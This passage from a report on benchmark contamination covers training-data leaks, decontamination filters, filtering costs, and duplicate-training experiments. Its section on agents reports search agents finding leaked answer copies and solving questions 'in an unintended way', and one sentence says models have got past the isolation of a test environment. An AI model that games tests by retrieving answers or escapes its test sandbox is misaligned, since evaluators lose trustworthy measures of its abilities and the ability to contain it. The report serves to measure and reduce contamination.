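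Cursor did not say whether the snapshot contained the test tasks or only the code that some of them are about. If it contained only the code, the contamination would be derivative under Angulo and colleagues' classification, but it could still help the model. A programmer who already knows a codebase can find the right file and follow its conventions faster than a newcomer.

Cursor also trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of data about how people and AI agents use its product, and CursorBench draws on traffic from the same product. Some test tasks could therefore resemble sessions in the training data even without the snapshot. Cursor does not report checking for this.

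The company did not always leave the score out. Cursor's product page for Grok 4.5 listed CursorBench among the model's results. For the later Grok 4.7, Cursor reports a score of 48.6% on a newer version, CursorBench 4.1.

Anthropic made a related mistake with ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. It first stated that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the benchmark's public training puzzles. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) disclosed that the training data also included the public test puzzles. The company also replaced a graph of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set, which it had not used in training. Training on the public test puzzles inflates the corrected scores only if it helped the model solve the semi-private ones.

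Outsiders could hardly have discovered either mistake from the models' answers alone. Cursor's codebase is private, so nobody outside the company could have searched a web crawl for it, and a good score on abstract puzzles looks the same whether or not the model was trained on the test set.

### Answers that agents found during a test

Agents leave better evidence of contamination because their logs show which pages they opened. The table gives the share of questions for which an agent found, during the test, a copy of the benchmark with answers or the answer itself. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web.

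| Benchmark | Agent | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Three Perplexity agents | 3.4% each |
| GPQA | Three Perplexity agents | 1.9% to 4.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Three Perplexity agents | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| MedMCQA | Tongyi Deep Research | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | Tongyi Deep Research | 7.7% |
| Medbullets (medical exam questions) | Tongyi Deep Research | 3.0% |
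| MedQA | Tongyi Deep Research | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | Tongyi Deep Research | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA (difficult medical questions) | Tongyi Deep Research | 0.9% |
| BrowseComp | Claude Opus 4.6, several agents together | 0.9% |

The Perplexity figures come from the Scale AI study by Han and colleagues, who counted only copies on Hugging Face. They also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect this is because those agents' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

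Han and colleagues saw accuracy fall by 15% after blocking the site. If that means 15 percentage points, the copies raised the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point (3.4% of the questions times 15 points). The researchers argue that small differences matter on this benchmark, where OpenAI's o3 was only 2.2 points ahead of o4-mini. Half a point is too little to reverse that order, but it could change the order of models with closer scores.

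Agents may also find answers outside Hugging Face. In another test, Han and colleagues limited the agents to web pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that newer pages, such as copies of the questions or discussions of them, had helped. But newer pages can also contain legitimate information, and the date filter relied on data that some pages lack. On GPQA, the filter made almost no difference, because the agents could answer most of the questions without searching.

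#### Exposure through medical websites

The Tongyi figures come from Wang and colleagues, who tested this open-source agent from Alibaba. They used a language model to judge whether the pages the agent opened contained the answer. On Medbullets, where people had checked the questions by hand, this method found 83.3% of the true cases and raised no false alarms, so the rates in the table are probably slightly low.

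Another agent, Google's Gemini Deep Research, had far more exposure on MedQA, one of the same benchmarks. For 60 of 100 sampled questions, it visited pages that contained both the question and the answer. Exposure therefore depends heavily on the agent and how it searches.

Wang and colleagues report that search-time contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure matches the difference between Tongyi's score on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no suspicious web addresses (20.78%). But its searches returned the answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could raise the score by at most 2 points. The rest of the difference depends on questions for which a site such as GitHub only appeared in the search results, or the agent found the question without its answer.

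The samples are also small. The agent correctly answered 21 of the 72 questions with suspicious addresses and 16 of the other 77. That gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that Tongyi used leaked answers is much stronger for MedMCQA, where it found answers to about 500 questions and scored over 95% on them.

#### BrowseComp

Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 6 March 2026, a month after the model's release. An improved detection process had found 11 questions that agents working together had solved in an unintended way. The company blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the agents still got eight of the 11 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

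The formula for score inflation gives 0.24 points here, because about 0.87% of the questions were exposed and accuracy on them fell from 100% to 73% without the leaks. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong instead, it would have deducted 0.87 points, more than three times as much.

It did take that simpler approach for its best single-agent result. The new process found three cases the old one had missed, and Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. A similar correction in February had lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0%. These changes are small, but the company found the cases only after it improved its detection, and there may be others it still misses.

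Blocking leaked pages does not stop a model from answering BrowseComp questions from memory. The Decoder reports an experiment in which MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on the benchmark without a search tool. The experiment does not show whether the model had seen the questions or only knew the facts. Either would let a model score on BrowseComp without the web research ability it is meant to test.

Angulo and colleagues report that models have also got past the isolation of a test environment.

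### Checks in recent system cards

Developers have begun to describe some of their own checks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, includes a test for memorised solutions to SWE-bench. According to an online summary of that card, another Claude model compares each fix with the gold patch and gives it a memorisation score between 0 and 1. The score is hard to interpret for short fixes, because if there is only one sensible way to correct a line, a model that works out the answer will produce the same text as one that remembers it.

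The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes precautions for Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the benchmark and restricted which web addresses the model could open. Another Claude model then reviewed every log for answers from sources specific to the exam, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. Marking them wrong probably makes the reported score slightly too low, since the BrowseComp rerun suggests the model could have solved some of those questions anyway.

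In the same card, however, Anthropic says that contamination "cannot be ruled out" for ArXivMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems made from the abstracts of new research papers. Anthropic used problems from June 2026, but the model's training data also runs to June 2026, and Anthropic says it has not checked for overlap.

The model scored 91.33% without tools, compared with 86.73% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of 49 problems, that lead is between two and three problems, so a few memorized abstracts could account for all of it. The developer could easily have checked this by removing any problem whose abstract appeared in the training data, a check nobody else can perform.

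Each of these checks covers a few benchmarks, and no system card in the disclosure audit described earlier fully reported a control for any type of contamination. If a developer says only that it filters its training data, readers cannot tell whether the filter caught the benchmark items used to compute a particular score.

### Why the known cases do not give a rate

These cases show that contamination happens in leading commercial models, through both training and web search. Its frequency cannot be inferred from them, because a case becomes known only if someone can find it and is willing to publish it.

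Contamination is easier to find when a developer is open about its data and evaluations. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data because its developers had published that data. Anthropic reviewed the logs for Claude Opus 4.6 and then revised its published scores. A company that kept its data private and never reviewed its logs would have no reported cases, even if its scores were more inflated. The number of known cases for each developer therefore partly reflects how much it discloses.

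The choice of what to test also affects which cases are reported. Han and colleagues concentrated on Perplexity's agents because the company's interface let them block individual sites and filter pages by date. Angulo and colleagues note that most known cases of acquired contamination involve highly capable agents, but that only tests of agents produce the logs needed to detect such contamination.

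Estimating how often released models are contaminated would require running the same check on many models and publishing the clean results as well as the contaminated ones. OpenAI took a small step toward this with SWE-bench Verified, applying one procedure to models from three companies and finding signs of exposure in all of them. Exposure to that benchmark is probably common among leading models, since its tasks come from popular public code. The result is weak evidence about benchmarks whose questions have never been online.

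## Filtering test items out of trillions of tokens

Developers who know which benchmarks they will report can search their training data for the test items and delete any they find. Xu, Guan and colleagues argued in 2024 that deletion could never be complete, and their first reason was the size of pre-training corpora. Several developers have since published their filters in enough detail to estimate what resources a more thorough search would need and how much it would still miss.

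### The K2-Horizon filter

The K2-Horizon models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and four of the six trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The K2 team searched its training data with a modified version of decon, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which also makes the Olmo models. *K2-Horizon* describes these steps:

1. Split each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage. A document that copies only the question then scores lower than one that copies the whole item.
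2. Index the 8-grams of the test items as hashes (short numbers computed from the text) and look for them in every training document.
3. Where one turns up, extend the match token by token.
4. Score the overlap. Unusual wording adds more to the score than stock phrases do, and the shorter the test item, the closer the match has to be.
5. Delete the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher, and log the deletion.

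The tool's default for questions is 5 tokens. The team raised it to 8 so that a match would need a longer overlap.

At most 0.026% of the documents in any data source matched, and in nearly all the sources with matches the rate was 0.01% or less. When the team compiled its figures, it had deleted 88,625 documents and had two sources left to finish. But a tiny share of a huge corpus can contain several copies of every question in a benchmark, so the last column of the table divides the number of matches by the number of test questions.

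| Benchmark | Matches | Documents deleted | Matches per test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 117,227 | 66,296 | 8.4 |
| GSM8K | 5,218 | 966 | 4.0 |
| MATH-500 | 1,619 | 1,462 | 3.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MMLU figure may be somewhat too high, because the team limited its count to test questions for GSM8K and the ARC science benchmarks but not for the others. The GSM8K matches averaged more than five per document, so many of those documents must have been partial copies of the dataset rather than pages that happened to quote one problem.

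The team searched for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 whose results it reports. Documents that matched the others stayed in the corpus, so the filter does not protect outsiders' tests of K2-Horizon on those benchmarks. The team had already run the search, so computing power cannot explain this choice. It gives no reason, but it may have wanted to avoid deleting false matches that nobody had checked.

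The team did not measure how many paraphrases and translations, which its filter cannot find, are still in the corpus.

### What the Olmo team found

The Olmo team built a tool called decon while developing its own model. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that decon saves time by checking n-grams at regular intervals through a document instead of at every position. When an n-gram matches a test item, decon checks the n-grams on both sides and removes the document if enough of them also match.

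The first version of the tool did not work on two reading benchmarks. A preprocessing fault let copies of SQuAD v2 through, and DROP was hard to filter because its questions are short and refer to a long passage, so the tool now handles questions, answers and passages separately. For multiple-choice tests, the team also began matching the full text of the answer, since a letter from A to D matches almost anything. Five years earlier, a bug had similarly disabled part of GPT-3's filter.

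The Olmo team searched much less of its corpus than the K2-Horizon team did. It concentrated on the data for teaching the model to handle long documents and on mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that used about 100 billion tokens of selected text. The main pre-training corpus had about 6 trillion tokens. The team's reason was that models seem to memorise most strongly near the end of training. The planted-item experiments only partly support this, because in some of them copies spread evenly through training had the largest effect. A search of mid-training data also could not catch the ZebraLogic puzzles, which were in a post-training dataset.

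Even in this small part of the data, the team found complete validation and test sets. Many came from Flan, a public collection of training examples made by inserting questions from existing benchmarks into templates. For some benchmarks, the team also tests on the training questions to get a larger sample, so it removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples, mostly as a precaution.

To measure the effect, the team ran mid-training twice, once with the filtered data and once with the unfiltered data. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and a set of maths problems were substantially lower with the filtered data. Part of the drop may be a loss of legitimate practice, since the filter removed training examples as well as test items. On GSM8K, the model did better with the filtered data, although the unfiltered data contained the entire benchmark. Following the developers of another open model, the team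 attributes this to the leaked copies having a different format from the test.

### Searching by meaning

Finding a reworded copy of a test item requires comparing meanings. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A developer can then score each training example's similarity to each test item, up to a maximum of 1, and delete every example that scores above a chosen threshold.

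Filtering by a similarity threshold alone removes far too much data. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning data, a threshold of 0.80 removed over twelve times as many training items as a filter that used a language model to decide doubtful cases. In a sample of the items the threshold removed, 88% should have stayed. That share fell to 20% at a threshold of 0.95, but was 25% at 0.98.

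Word matching can also remove examples that contain no test items. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open multilingual model, lists a dataset that lost 17.41% of its examples (60,367 out of 346,751) to the filter. Most of these were false matches, which the report describes as common in multilingual data. Hardly any of the model's other text datasets lost more than 1%.

According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA combined the two methods. Its filter scores each training prompt by shared n-grams and by embedding similarity, then picks out roughly the 20 closest candidates for each test question. If a pair is similar enough, Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts, decides how they are related and rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the training example would give. NVIDIA removes examples that Claude considers contaminated and rates 3 or 4.

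To test the filter, NVIDIA made 13 kinds of changes to every question in GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The table shows how often the filter recognised the questions after each kind of change.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Placed among other questions | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
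| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted at random | 67.1% | 55.3% |

N-gram matching alone found only about a quarter of the altered versions. The judge made one mistake on 12,763 unrelated questions from similar benchmarks, far better than a bare threshold. Real training data, however, may contain unrelated questions that resemble the test items more closely. Some of the filter's misses may be harmless, because a question that has lost most of its words may no longer help in answering the original.

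On real data, the filter matched a quarter of the MATH-500 problems. Several appeared in Chinese translation, some with a different final step, such as asking for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction. These versions share almost no n-grams with the originals, but a model trained on them still learns the answer.

NVIDIA describes using this filter on its post-training data, which is far smaller than a pre-training corpus. It is unclear whether a developer could afford similar filtering for pre-training data. Xu, Guan and colleagues predicted that the cost would be prohibitive.

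### What a deeper search would cost

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 GB of text in about two days on eight H100 chips, or 384 chip-hours. They did not have the budget to embed the full Olmo 3 corpus, so they used 1% of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data they studied.

Suppose a developer wants to do the same for a corpus of 27 trillion tokens. At four bytes a token, that is 108 TB of text:

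384 chip-hours × 108,000 GB ÷ 260 GB ≈ 160,000 chip-hours

The two-day figure may be too low. The embedding model has 8 billion parameters and needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's rated speed, the job takes 300,000 chip-hours. To finish in two days, the chips must have run almost twice as fast, which is unusually good. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the job would cost $320,000 by the two-day figure and $600,000 by the slower estimate.

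Training takes much more compute than searching. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each one the model uses for that token. The table applies this rule and the same chip speed to two sizes of model. Both are hypothetical runs on 27 trillion tokens, but the percentages would be the same for any corpus size, because the compute needed for searching and for training grows in proportion to the text.

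| Model size | Active parameters | Chip-hours to train | Cost of the search relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest K2-Horizon model | 23.6 billion | 2.7 million | 6% to 11% |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 46 million | 0.4% to 0.7% |

Judging the matches should add little to the total cost. With 200,000 test items, 100 candidates for each and 2,000 tokens per pair, the judge model would process 40 billion tokens, or about 0.15% of the corpus. Even if it cost thirty times as much per token as the embedding model, it would raise the total by less than 5%. With a fixed limit on candidates per test item, the number of pairs need not grow with the corpus, but a limit of 100 would miss some copies of very common problems.

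Developers already use comparable amounts of compute to prepare data. NVIDIA translated English documents into Indian languages with a 31-billion-parameter model, which took 0.335 chip-hours per million tokens of English. At that rate, the 1.36 trillion tokens of input for its twelve main languages would take about 455,000 chip-hours, not counting quality checks. That is more than either estimate for the embedding search, though NVIDIA may have used different chips.

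The cost of an embedding search is therefore not prohibitive for a leading developer. Cost is closer to prohibitive for a university group, or for a developer that wants a large model to process every document. At NVIDIA's translation rate, processing 27 trillion tokens would take 9 million chip-hours, more than three times as many as training the smaller model in the table. Reading a document and giving a verdict would take less compute than translating it, but probably still a lot.

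The estimate covers only copies that an embedding search can find. The mildest level of contamination defined by Xu, Guan and colleagues also includes any text on a benchmark's topic. More computing power would not solve this problem, because removing all text on MMLU's topics would leave little in the corpus about law, medicine or history.

### Why the last copy is hard to remove

Suppose a filter catches each copy of a test item with probability *q*, and the corpus contains *K* copies. If the filter's success on one copy has no bearing on its success on another,

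probability that every copy goes = *q*ᴷ

A filter that catches 99% of copies removes every copy of a test item 90% of the time if there are 10 copies, but only 37% of the time if there are 100. The table adds three of NVIDIA's measured rates.

| Type of copy | *q* | All of 10 copies removed | All of 100 copies removed | Average number left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed for illustration | 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 1 |
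| Paraphrase, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.972 | 75% | 6% | 3 |
| Paraphrase, GPQA Diamond | 0.932 | 49% | Under 0.1% | 7 |
| Translation, GPQA Diamond | 0.794 | 10% | Almost never | 21 |

Real benchmarks have enough copies for this to matter. If K2-Horizon's filter caught 99% of the MMLU copies, it would have missed about 1,200, which could expose up to 1,200 of the roughly 14,000 questions. *K* may be much larger for easy programming exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that each MBPP problem has between tens and one hundred semantic duplicates in the data they searched, and they searched only 1% of the pre-training text. Elsewhere they estimate that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. That would imply far more than a hundred copies, so the true number is very uncertain.

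The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a filter tends to miss copies of the same kind together, as when the preprocessing fault let SQuAD v2 through. In the extreme case, a filter catches either all the copies or none, and the chance of complete removal is 99% however many there are. But a failure then leaves every copy in the corpus instead of one or two. NVIDIA's filter can also miss copies when there are many of them, because its judge checks only the closest candidates for each question and the rest stay in the corpus.

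Complete removal is thus unlikely for any widely copied benchmark, and a larger computing budget would not help much. But a filter with a *q* of 0.99 reduces 100 copies to about one, and the planted-item experiments suggest that a single copy often leaves little trace in a long training run. Paraphrases and translations are more worrying because more of them survive the filter.

### Canaries and content tags

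Benchmark authors can make their files easier to find by including a canary in each one. A canary is a long random string, accompanied by a request that developers keep any document containing it out of their training data. Searching for one fixed string is simple and produces almost no false matches. The canary can also be used to check a trained model, because a model that can recite the string must have trained on text that included it.

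BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, includes a canary string. Parts of it still entered GPT-4's training data by mistake, as OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report, and OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results. Neither *K2-Horizon* nor *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* lists a canary check among its decontamination steps. Two reports are too few to show how common such checks are, but benchmark authors clearly cannot count on them.

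A content tag would extend the idea to web pages. It would be a machine-readable label marking pages that contain test material, much like the robots.txt files that list pages crawlers should skip. Crawlers would have to respect the tag voluntarily, and nobody can measure how many would while tags are only a proposal.

Both kinds of marker protect the original file better than its contents. NVIDIA found near-verbatim descriptions of Terminal-Bench tasks in its reinforcement learning prompts, with new set-up instructions in front and different file paths. Anyone who copies a task this way can easily omit the marker. Copies that keep the marker are mostly exact, so an n-gram search would catch them anyway.

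### Tests that do not exist yet

Every filter needs a list of the items to remove, so a developer that finishes training in June cannot filter out a benchmark released in September. Neither a smaller corpus nor unlimited computing power would change this.

Benchmarks released after a model's training cutoff are often built from older public documents. The bug descriptions and fixes in SWE-bench Verified, for example, were all on GitHub before the benchmark existed. The K2 team assembled training data from the same kind of material. It collected GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept those that had been accepted, had a written description and changed no more than 15 files. It stored each description with the code before and after the change. A new benchmark built from older pull requests could easily include some that K2-Horizon was trained on.

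The developer could prevent this only by removing every document that might one day become a test. For programming, that would mean most public code, and for medicine, the published case reports that Angulo and colleagues use as their example. But models also learn to program and to reason about patients from these documents. When NVIDIA added repositories, pull requests and related discussions to a late stage of training, its model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 48.4% to 61.8% in one test set-up. Much of that gain may be real skill, which a developer would lose by removing the material to protect future benchmarks.

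A developer can still search its old corpus when a new benchmark appears. The search comes too late to change the trained model, but it can identify the exposed items. The developer can then report a separate score for the rest and remove the copies before training the next model. Outsiders can run the same search only if they have the corpus. The K2 team has published most of its pre-training data, so anyone who builds a new benchmark can check how many of its items appear in that data.

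## Paraphrased and AI-written copies of test items

Xu, Guan and colleagues' second reason for calling full removal impracticable is that language models keep rewriting the text that later models train on. A rewritten test item is a problem only if it gets past the filters and still helps a model answer the original. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reworded test items from benchmarks including MMLU and GSM8K, and the copies got past n-gram filters. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the copies scored about as well as GPT-4 on those benchmarks.

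Yang and colleagues proposed finding reworded copies with an embedding search and having a strong model, such as GPT-4, judge the matches, much like NVIDIA's later filter. They trained on reworded test sets deliberately, so their result indicates how large the effect can be but gives little evidence of its usual size. The usual size depends on how many reworded copies end up in training data by accident and how much that many copies help.

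### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates in 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all the post-training data for one version of the model, about 350 million pieces of text in total. Their search had four steps.

1. An embedding model processed every piece of text and every test item, so that the researchers could compare their meanings.
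2. For each test item, the researchers took the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets, and picked 100 from each group.
3. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each of these texts was a semantic duplicate of the item.
4. Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that the first model had flagged.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of 468 Codeforces problems. Only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so finding the rest required checking more distant matches. Of the two reasoning benchmarks, ZebraLogic had many exact duplicates but few semantic ones, and MuSR, a set of long murder-mystery stories, had neither kind.

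The researchers then had a language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by how the two texts were related.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Solution in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Translation into another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
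| The opposite task, solved by the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem, solved by the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Most people would call the first few rows copies, but the last row, which is the largest for both benchmarks, is much more debatable. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the biggest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the corpus asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both if each 0 is counted as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a model trained on the list problem still has to find that step.

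The instructions for the recheck were to judge whether the text provides "significant algorithmic insight" into a major part of the problem, which is a looser standard than the paper's definition of a semantic duplicate.

The first judge's instructions for MBPP were also to ignore any solutions and compare only the tasks. One of the resulting pairs matches a problem about the volume of a sphere with a short C function. The function has a bug that makes every volume a quarter too small, because 4/3 is integer division in C and gives 1. A model could still learn the formula from it, and the same expression gives the right answer in Python.

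#### How far to trust the judge

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent. It missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test item was a special case of the training text. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. The researchers conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds.

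That follows only if false matches are rare, because the judge read about 500 candidates for each problem. If it and the second model together wrongly accepted one candidate in 200, each problem would have about 2.5 false duplicates on average, which is about the same as the average number of confirmed Codeforces pairs per problem. The 75.9% figure could therefore be too high as well as too low. The MBPP result is more reliable, since the judge accepted about 40% of the close matches, far more than its errors could explain.

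### How existing filters performed

The researchers ran several published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. The table gives the share that each would have removed.

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (matching strings of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
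| These and three other methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

This is strong evidence that matching words does not remove semantic duplicates. The percentages may slightly understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already cleaned some of this data and may have removed the copies that were easiest to catch. But even a filter that caught several times as many pairs would miss most of them.

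NVIDIA's filter combines an embedding search with an AI judge, which none of the methods in the comparison did. It detected more than 93% of paraphrases in its developers' tests. But paraphrases are only 10% to 19% of the natural duplicates in the earlier table, and NVIDIA did not test pairs that share only an algorithm. Among nine model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned filtering by meaning, and it gave no details.

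They also trained two smaller models to do the judging with less compute. The one for Codeforces caught 107 of 128 duplicates in a test and wrongly flagged three of 384 other texts. Those results are good, but a quarter of the test pairs were duplicates, and duplicates are much rarer in real training data. If the model were run on 100,000 candidates that included 100 duplicates, it would catch about 84 and wrongly flag about 780 other texts. A developer with plenty of data might accept losing those 780 texts, but one with little specialised data might not.

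### Training on duplicates

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Olmo 3. They split each benchmark in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items from both halves. Each training example included a worked solution written by Claude Opus 4.5. As a control, they also tested the model on a second benchmark from a related field. They called the result "shallow generalization" if scores rose on both halves but stayed flat on the control.

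A MuSR problem is a long story with two suspects, built from a diagram of clues about means, motive and opportunity. The researchers made each duplicate by writing a new story from the same diagram. In some versions, they also changed the clues about the innocent suspect. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Training text | Items with duplicates | Other half | Control |
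|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| | New story, same clues | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| | New story, innocent suspect's clues changed | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| | Paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| | Paraphrased, with new categories and reordered clues | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
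| | Rewritten in Python | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries that did not appear in its training data in any form as on those with duplicates there. If it had memorized the murderers, its score would have risen more on the mysteries with duplicates. It seems to have learned how to work through this kind of story, and part of that skill came from the worked solutions. In a shorter run, the model reached about 86% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and about 82% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

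The researchers also trained the model on the texts in Olmo 3's corpus that were most similar to MuSR items without being duplicates. This barely changed the score, and they conclude that similarity of topic is not enough to raise it. The MuSR result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the corpus contained no murder mysteries of this type and even the most similar texts were not very similar.

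Training on semantic duplicates barely improved the model's ZebraLogic score, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered it. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the altered puzzles and their solutions differed too much from the originals. The model had also trained on about half of the original puzzles beforehand, because of the error in Olmo 3's post-training data, so its starting score was contaminated and it had already seen many of the "unseen" puzzles.

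The rewritten copies of MBPP, however, raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by more than they raised the score on MBPP itself. The HumanEval gain is about 2.2 standard errors, while the 7-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP is only about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance. The simplest explanation is that the model had become somewhat better at short Python exercises.

The other two controls are poor, so a flat score on either is weak evidence that the learning was narrow. The MuSR control is a set of detective puzzles on which the model scored 28%, and guessing would give about 24%. A model scoring that close to chance may improve at detective work without its score changing. The ZebraLogic control consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids.

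#### The experiment at a natural dose

In those runs the model trained almost entirely on duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment with a proportion of duplicates meant to match real training data. They had estimated that any given MBPP problem has 4 duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. They made four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries, mixed these 500 into 9,500 ordinary post-training examples, and trained three models on the mixture for ten passes. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in the mixture.

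| Model | No duplicates | Exact duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Gain from semantic duplicates | Same gain after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% | 11.4 points | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% | 9.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 11.4 points | 12.6 points |

All three gains after ten passes are statistically significant. On the mysteries that did have duplicates, the models gained 13 to 17 points. The effect is more convincing because it appeared in three models, but the significance tests compare answers to the same questions, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

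The description of the dose as natural needs several qualifications:

- The rate comes from MBPP, a set of simple exercises that many people write up. The natural rate for MuSR in Olmo 3's data was zero.
- The estimate is very uncertain, because the paper's own count of MBPP duplicates is far lower, as mentioned earlier.
- Each mystery had its realistic share of duplicates, but because all 125 had them at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples.
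- Over ten passes, the models read four duplicates of each mystery ten times. Olmo 3 showed no gain at all after five.

Part of Olmo 3's gap also opened because the clean model got worse, falling from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. All three models started between 50% and 55% on these mysteries, where guessing between two suspects gives 50%, so they could hardly do the task before the training. A model that already solved most of them would have less to learn from a few hundred more. The experiment is good evidence that a modest amount of closely related practice can raise a weak score by about 10 points, but it does not establish that contamination adds 10 points to typical benchmark scores.

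#### Why the gains reached other items

These results seem to conflict with the planted-item experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which small models pre-trained on exact copies of MATH solved almost none of the reworded problems. The two studies differed in several ways that probably matter.

The models started with very different abilities. Those in the MATH experiment were probably too small to adapt a memorised solution to a changed question. A fully trained model with 7 billion parameters can already follow a story and draw conclusions from it, and only needs to learn to apply those skills to a murder mystery.

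Exact copies and rewritten versions of a problem can also teach a model different things. A model that reads one text repeatedly can predict it better just by memorizing the wording. Several versions of a problem share little except the method, so the model benefits mainly from learning the method. This fits the MBPP results, where exact copies helped mainly with the copied items and rewritten ones helped about equally with both halves of the benchmark. However, exact copies helped Qwen3.5 on unseen mysteries as much as semantic duplicates did, perhaps because the worked solutions contained the method either way.

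The tests also differ. A MuSR answer is a choice between two names, and every mystery follows the same plan, while MATH covers many kinds of problem and needs an exact answer at the end of a long solution. The studies differ in all these respects at once, so they cannot show which matters most. The same Olmo 3 model gained nothing from reworded ZebraLogic puzzles, which is a reason not to explain the results by model ability alone.

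### GPQA in the training data of Soofi S

Soofi S is an open German and English model, funded by the German government and trained on about 27 trillion tokens. In July 2026 Elie Bakouch, an AI researcher, reported that its training data contained a lightly reworded copy of GPQA Diamond, and one of the developers acknowledged it. The corrected technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), describes the incident.

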